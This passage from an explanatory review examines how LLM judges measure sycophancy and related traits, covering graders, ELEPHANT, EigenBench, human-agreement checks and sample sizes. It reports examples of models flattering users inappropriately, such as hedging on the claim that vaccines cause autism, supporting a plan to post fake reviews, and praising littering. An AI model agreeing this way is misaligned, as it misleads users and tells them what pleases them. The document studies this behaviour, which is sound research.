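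The researchers' examples show why a judge looking for praise or warmth would miss some sycophancy. One user asked how vaccines cause autism. The sycophantic answer never agreed that they do, but it called the science "complex and still debated" when the evidence is clearly against the claim. Another user's daughter had become ill after a landlord ignored black mould, and the user planned to attack the landlord's ratings from several accounts. The sycophantic answer rightly sympathised, but it also went along with the plan, which was wrong. Asking a judge "Which answer is more validating?" doesn't separate the sympathy from the support for the plan.

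To check the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 responses, discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The grader matched their majority label on 275, or 92%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. It flagged all 131 responses that the majority considered inappropriate agreement, but also 24 of the 168 they considered acceptable, so the sycophancy rates it reports are probably somewhat too high. On 99 further items, it matched the labels agreed by five experts 92.9% of the time. People who had not helped to design the definition might agree with the grader less often.

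The same grader can detect fairly small shifts because it works on thousands of messages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write 3,298 messages, each pressing a doubtful claim in the voice of an invented person. Fourteen models answered every message with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. Because each model answered the same messages both times, many of the grader's errors should cancel out in the comparison.

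### Agreement on the trend but not on the pair

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the common explanation that models become sycophantic because people prefer answers that agree with them. They had Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade answers from three human preference datasets, and checked whether the preferred answer was the more agreeable one. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

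| Preferences | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers choosing the more helpful answer) | +10.6 | +7.1 | +9.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +10.2 | +9.2 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +1.5 | +3.4 |

All nine figures are positive, and every judge found the smallest gap in Community Alignment. The judges agreed much less on individual pairs. Any two judges gave the same verdict on which answer was more validating for 54% to 61% of pairs (kappa 0.29 to 0.41). Each judge rated 40% to 46% of pairs as ties, and disagreement over ties accounts for much of the low kappa.

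The judges scored each answer separately on the seven-step scale instead of comparing two answers directly, and the researchers treated the answer with the higher score as more validating. Such a coarse scale produces many ties, as it does for overall quality. Judges that saw both answers might therefore agree more often, but they might also invent differences between equally validating answers.

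Many of the judges' disagreements seem to cancel out over thousands of pairs, as they do in rankings of overall quality. But all three judges could share an error, such as treating polite phrasing as agreement. Two of the judges also come from the same company, and those two agreed with each other most.

The gaps are small whichever model is the judge. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the preferred Community Alignment answer was more agreeable in 15.8% of pairs and less agreeable in 14.3%, so it was more agreeable in 52.5% of untied pairs. Detecting an advantage that small would take about 2,500 untied pairs, or over 8,000 pairs in all. The average also combines very different results. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was +23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. For many valid claims, where agreement is appropriate, the gap was positive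 in all three collections. If the judge had measured only agreeableness, preferences for agreement with valid and invalid claims would both have counted as a preference for flattery.

### Validation on easy pairs

Researchers usually support the use of a model to judge traits by showing that people agree with it, but the level of agreement depends on which answers people check. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, altered a model's internal activity to make its text more sycophantic, evil, impolite or humorous. GPT-4.1 mini scored the texts from 0 to 100. Two people also judged pairs of texts. On sycophancy, one agreed with GPT-4.1 mini on 27 of 30 pairs and the other on 28.

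Each of those pairs contained one text the judge had scored below 20 and one it had scored above 70. High agreement shows that the judge can tell strong sycophancy from almost none. That may be enough for this study, in which one alteration raised the sycophancy score by 42.5 points. But the agreement is only weak evidence that the judge could compare two ordinary chatbots whose answers it would score 35 and 40.

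Suppose people agree with a judge on 92% of clear pairs and 60% of close ones. If one in ten pairs in actual use is clear, overall agreement is 0.1 × 92% + 0.9 × 60%, or about 63%. Agreement measured on a validation set with only clear pairs would be 92%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they checked their grader. It matched the majority on 93.3% of responses when the three annotators were unanimous, but on only 22 of 28 (78.6%) when they split two to one. With so few split cases, the true rate for them could be from about 60% to 90%. The majority label is also less reliable when one of the three annotators disagrees, so some of the grader's "errors" may be reasonable judgements.

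People can disagree even about text written to show a trait strongly. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) had a model act out one extreme of a personality scale, such as joyful or miserable. Four annotators labelled each text as one extreme, the other or "hard to tell". Pairs of annotators agreed 76% of the time on average, and the judge agreed with annotators 73% of the time. The study covered 385 scales, many of them presumably harder to recognise than sycophancy. But the characters were deliberately exaggerated, and differences between two chatbots with default settings would be much harder to see.

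### Model replies against human ones

ELEPHANT, a benchmark of sycophancy in personal advice, compares models' answers with human ones. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) define the trait as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to maintain in company. They break it into five behaviours. For four of these, GPT-4o labelled each model and human answer to 3,027 requests for advice separately, according to whether it showed the behaviour.

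| Behaviour | Eight models, on average | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user emotionally | 76% | 22% |
| Uses hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only coping or a change of thinking | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% |

The fifth behaviour is endorsing conduct that others consider wrong. The test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. On average, the models sided with 42% of the posters whom the community had blamed. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

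These gaps are far larger than 0.2 standard deviations, so about ten answers from each side would be enough to detect the difference in emotional reassurance. Judging how much of that reassurance is excessive is harder. Someone upset about an unanswered text message may benefit from reassurance, and the people in the dataset were often blunt ("End it."). Cheng and colleagues say they do not treat the human answers as correct, so the first four rows show only that models write differently from these people. The Reddit test comes closer to measuring inappropriate agreement because it checks the model against a community verdict.

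Another version of the test needs no judge to label the moral stance. It presents the model with the same dispute from each person's side, in separate conversations. If the answers tell both people that they did nothing wrong, the model probably favours whoever is asking. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used 1,000 such pairs, and used a language model to label the other behaviours. The test compares two answers to different prompts without judging how warm or polite either one is.

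Narrow definitions made agreement fairly good in the original study. Three annotators familiar with the project labelled 150 answers per behaviour, and GPT-4o's kappa with their majority was at least 0.65 for each. The sample contained equal numbers of answers that GPT-4o had labelled yes and no, without excluding borderline ones. But agreement wasn't reliably this good with other judges and prompts. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) applied the definitions to relationship advice and compared three judges' scores with their own. For models' first replies, Gemini 3 Flash's estimates of how often the replies validated emotions were almost always within ten percentage points of the researchers', but its estimates of how often they accepted the user's framing were up to 50 points too high. Claude 3 Haiku did best on framing but overestimated validation by 21 to 57 points.

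Such errors can distort a comparison between models. On one type of prompt, Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, reported a rate of indirect language 56 points below the researchers' for GPT-5 mini's answers but only 13 points below for its own. Its labels would have shifted the gap between the two models by 43 points. Choi and colleagues picked the best judge for each behaviour, using Gemini 3 Flash for validation and indirect language and Claude 3 Haiku for framing. That seems sensible, though even Claude 3 Haiku made large errors on framing for some prompts.

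### Ranking models by trait

EigenBench uses pairwise comparison throughout. Eight models answered 1,000 questions from a Reddit discussion forum and judged each other's answers for kindness, conservatism and concern for nature. For each pair of answers, a third model acted as judge, commenting on each answer separately and then comparing the two on several criteria. One of the eight criteria for kindness was whether an answer seemed motivated by real or "performative" concern. Judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. If a judge's preference reversed when the order changed, the result was also counted as a tie. Each of the three rankings used about 30,000 comparisons.

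An extension of the Bradley–Terry model turns these verdicts into a score for each model. It allows judges to weigh aspects of kindness differently, and it gives more weight to the verdicts of models that score higher. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this weighting may not suit every trait, since a plain-spoken model isn't necessarily a good judge of plain speaking. The weighting would be risky for sycophancy if the models that flatter users also fail to notice flattery.

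Gemini 2.5 Pro came first for kindness with 1551 points and Llama 4 Maverick last with 1435. By the study's formula, a judge picking the kindest of all eight answers would choose Gemini's about 10^(116/400) = 1.95 times as often as Llama's. The method also detected the effect of training a small Llama model to be loving, with its lovingness score rising from 1426 by default to 1573 after training.

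Kimi K2 ranked first for concern for nature and last for conservatism. The judges were therefore not simply rewarding good answers, which would have made all three rankings similar. General quality could still have affected the kindness ranking, because people tend to approve of kindness, and a judge may rate an answer as kinder because it is better overall.

Seven people, including some of the researchers, made about 3,000 judgements to check the kindness verdicts. Each person's verdicts implied a score for each of eight models, with the scores adding up to 1. The differences between a person's scores and a judge model's, summed over the eight models, averaged 0.313. The reported average distance between two people was also 0.313, but it includes each person's distance of zero from themselves. Without those zeros it is 0.366, so people differed from each other slightly more than from the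 judge models. Each person saw only about 50 questions, so part of both distances must be noise. People also declared ties much more often than the judge models did, which fits the idea that many of these pairs of answers hardly differ in kindness.

Findeis and colleagues ask a different question, which traits people reward when they choose between answers. A judge says which answer shows more of a trait, or chooses "both" or "neither". The researchers then calculate

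strength = κ × relevance,

where relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer, and κ is the agreement between its picks and people's preferences. On general Chatbot Arena data, the strength was −0.07 for an avoidant tone, so voters tended to prefer the less evasive answer.

That figure could mean that voters strongly dislike a rare fault or slightly dislike a common one. The researchers set chance agreement at 50%, so κ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. If the judge found a difference in evasiveness in 20% of pairs, κ would be −0.35, and voters would have chosen the less evasive answer in 67.5% of those pairs. If it found a difference in 70% of pairs, voters would have chosen the less evasive answer in only 55% of them. An evaluator needs to see relevance and kappa separately to distinguish these cases.

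### Testing the remedies

Using many prompts is the best-tested remedy. In a larger EigenBench run with 37 models and 140,000 comparisons, Chang and colleagues repeatedly scored the models from two separate sets of verdicts. The difference between the two sets of scores fell roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the difference takes about four times as many comparisons.

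Rankings also depend on the kind of prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62 points above Grok 4 for kindness on the Reddit questions, but 99 points below it on questions that volunteers had written for a chatbot. More Reddit questions would have made the first result more precise without revealing the second. Few of the Reddit questions concerned nature, so the ranking for nature had many ties and wide margins of error. A test of sycophancy needs some prompts in which the user is wrong and some in which the user is right.

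The evidence on narrower definitions is mixed. When five models each wrote criteria for conservatism from the same ten principles, no model's score had a standard deviation above 16 points. This shows that paraphrasing the criteria matters little, but all five versions described the same idea, and a definition with different content can change what a judge rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 desirable qualities, chosen because judges were likely to confuse them with sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." A small Llama model trained to satisfy the 20 sets of criteria agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% after training on criteria that favoured the opposite qualities. For 20 randomly chosen qualities, the effect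 went in both directions. An evaluator who wants to measure warmth therefore needs to state that correcting the user doesn't count against it.

A tie option helps only if judges use it for the closest pairs. Suppose the shift is again 0.2 standard deviations and a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is small, which happens in 43% of comparisons. The more sycophantic model then wins 58% of the remaining comparisons instead of 55.6%, and the total number of comparisons needed falls from about 490 to about 380. If the judge declares the same number of ties at random, the total rises to about 850. EigenBench and Feedback Forensics both allow ties, but neither reports how trait verdicts change without them. For overall quality, Zarei and colleagues found that adding a tie option alone often made judges less consistent.

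There is a strong argument for giving the judge recorded facts, because it can't recognise inappropriate agreement without knowing, or guessing, whether the user is right. The judgements of the grader that uses these facts also match people's well. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not run the grader without the facts on the same responses, so we don't know how much the facts help. Their method also doesn't work for questions of taste or values that have no reference to check against.

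Evaluators can reduce the influence of general quality by removing bad answers first. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applied ELEPHANT to models at different stages of training and also reported results for only the answers that were coherent and addressed the user's situation. Between 15% and 48% of answers from models without chat training met both conditions, compared with over 90% from most of the later versions. Filtering stops incoherent text from looking unsycophantic, but it doesn't help when both answers are fluent and one is somewhat better.

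None of these studies reports how a judge's agreement with people changes as the two answers in a pair get closer on a trait, although this would be the most direct test of a judge meant to detect small shifts. A developer could draw 200 pairs at random from the actual comparison of two models and have three people judge each pair. Those 600 human verdicts would estimate the judge's agreement with the majority to within about seven percentage points. The developer could also add pairs that the judge scored equally or nearly equally, and report them separately, to show whether its verdicts on close pairs are better than guessing.
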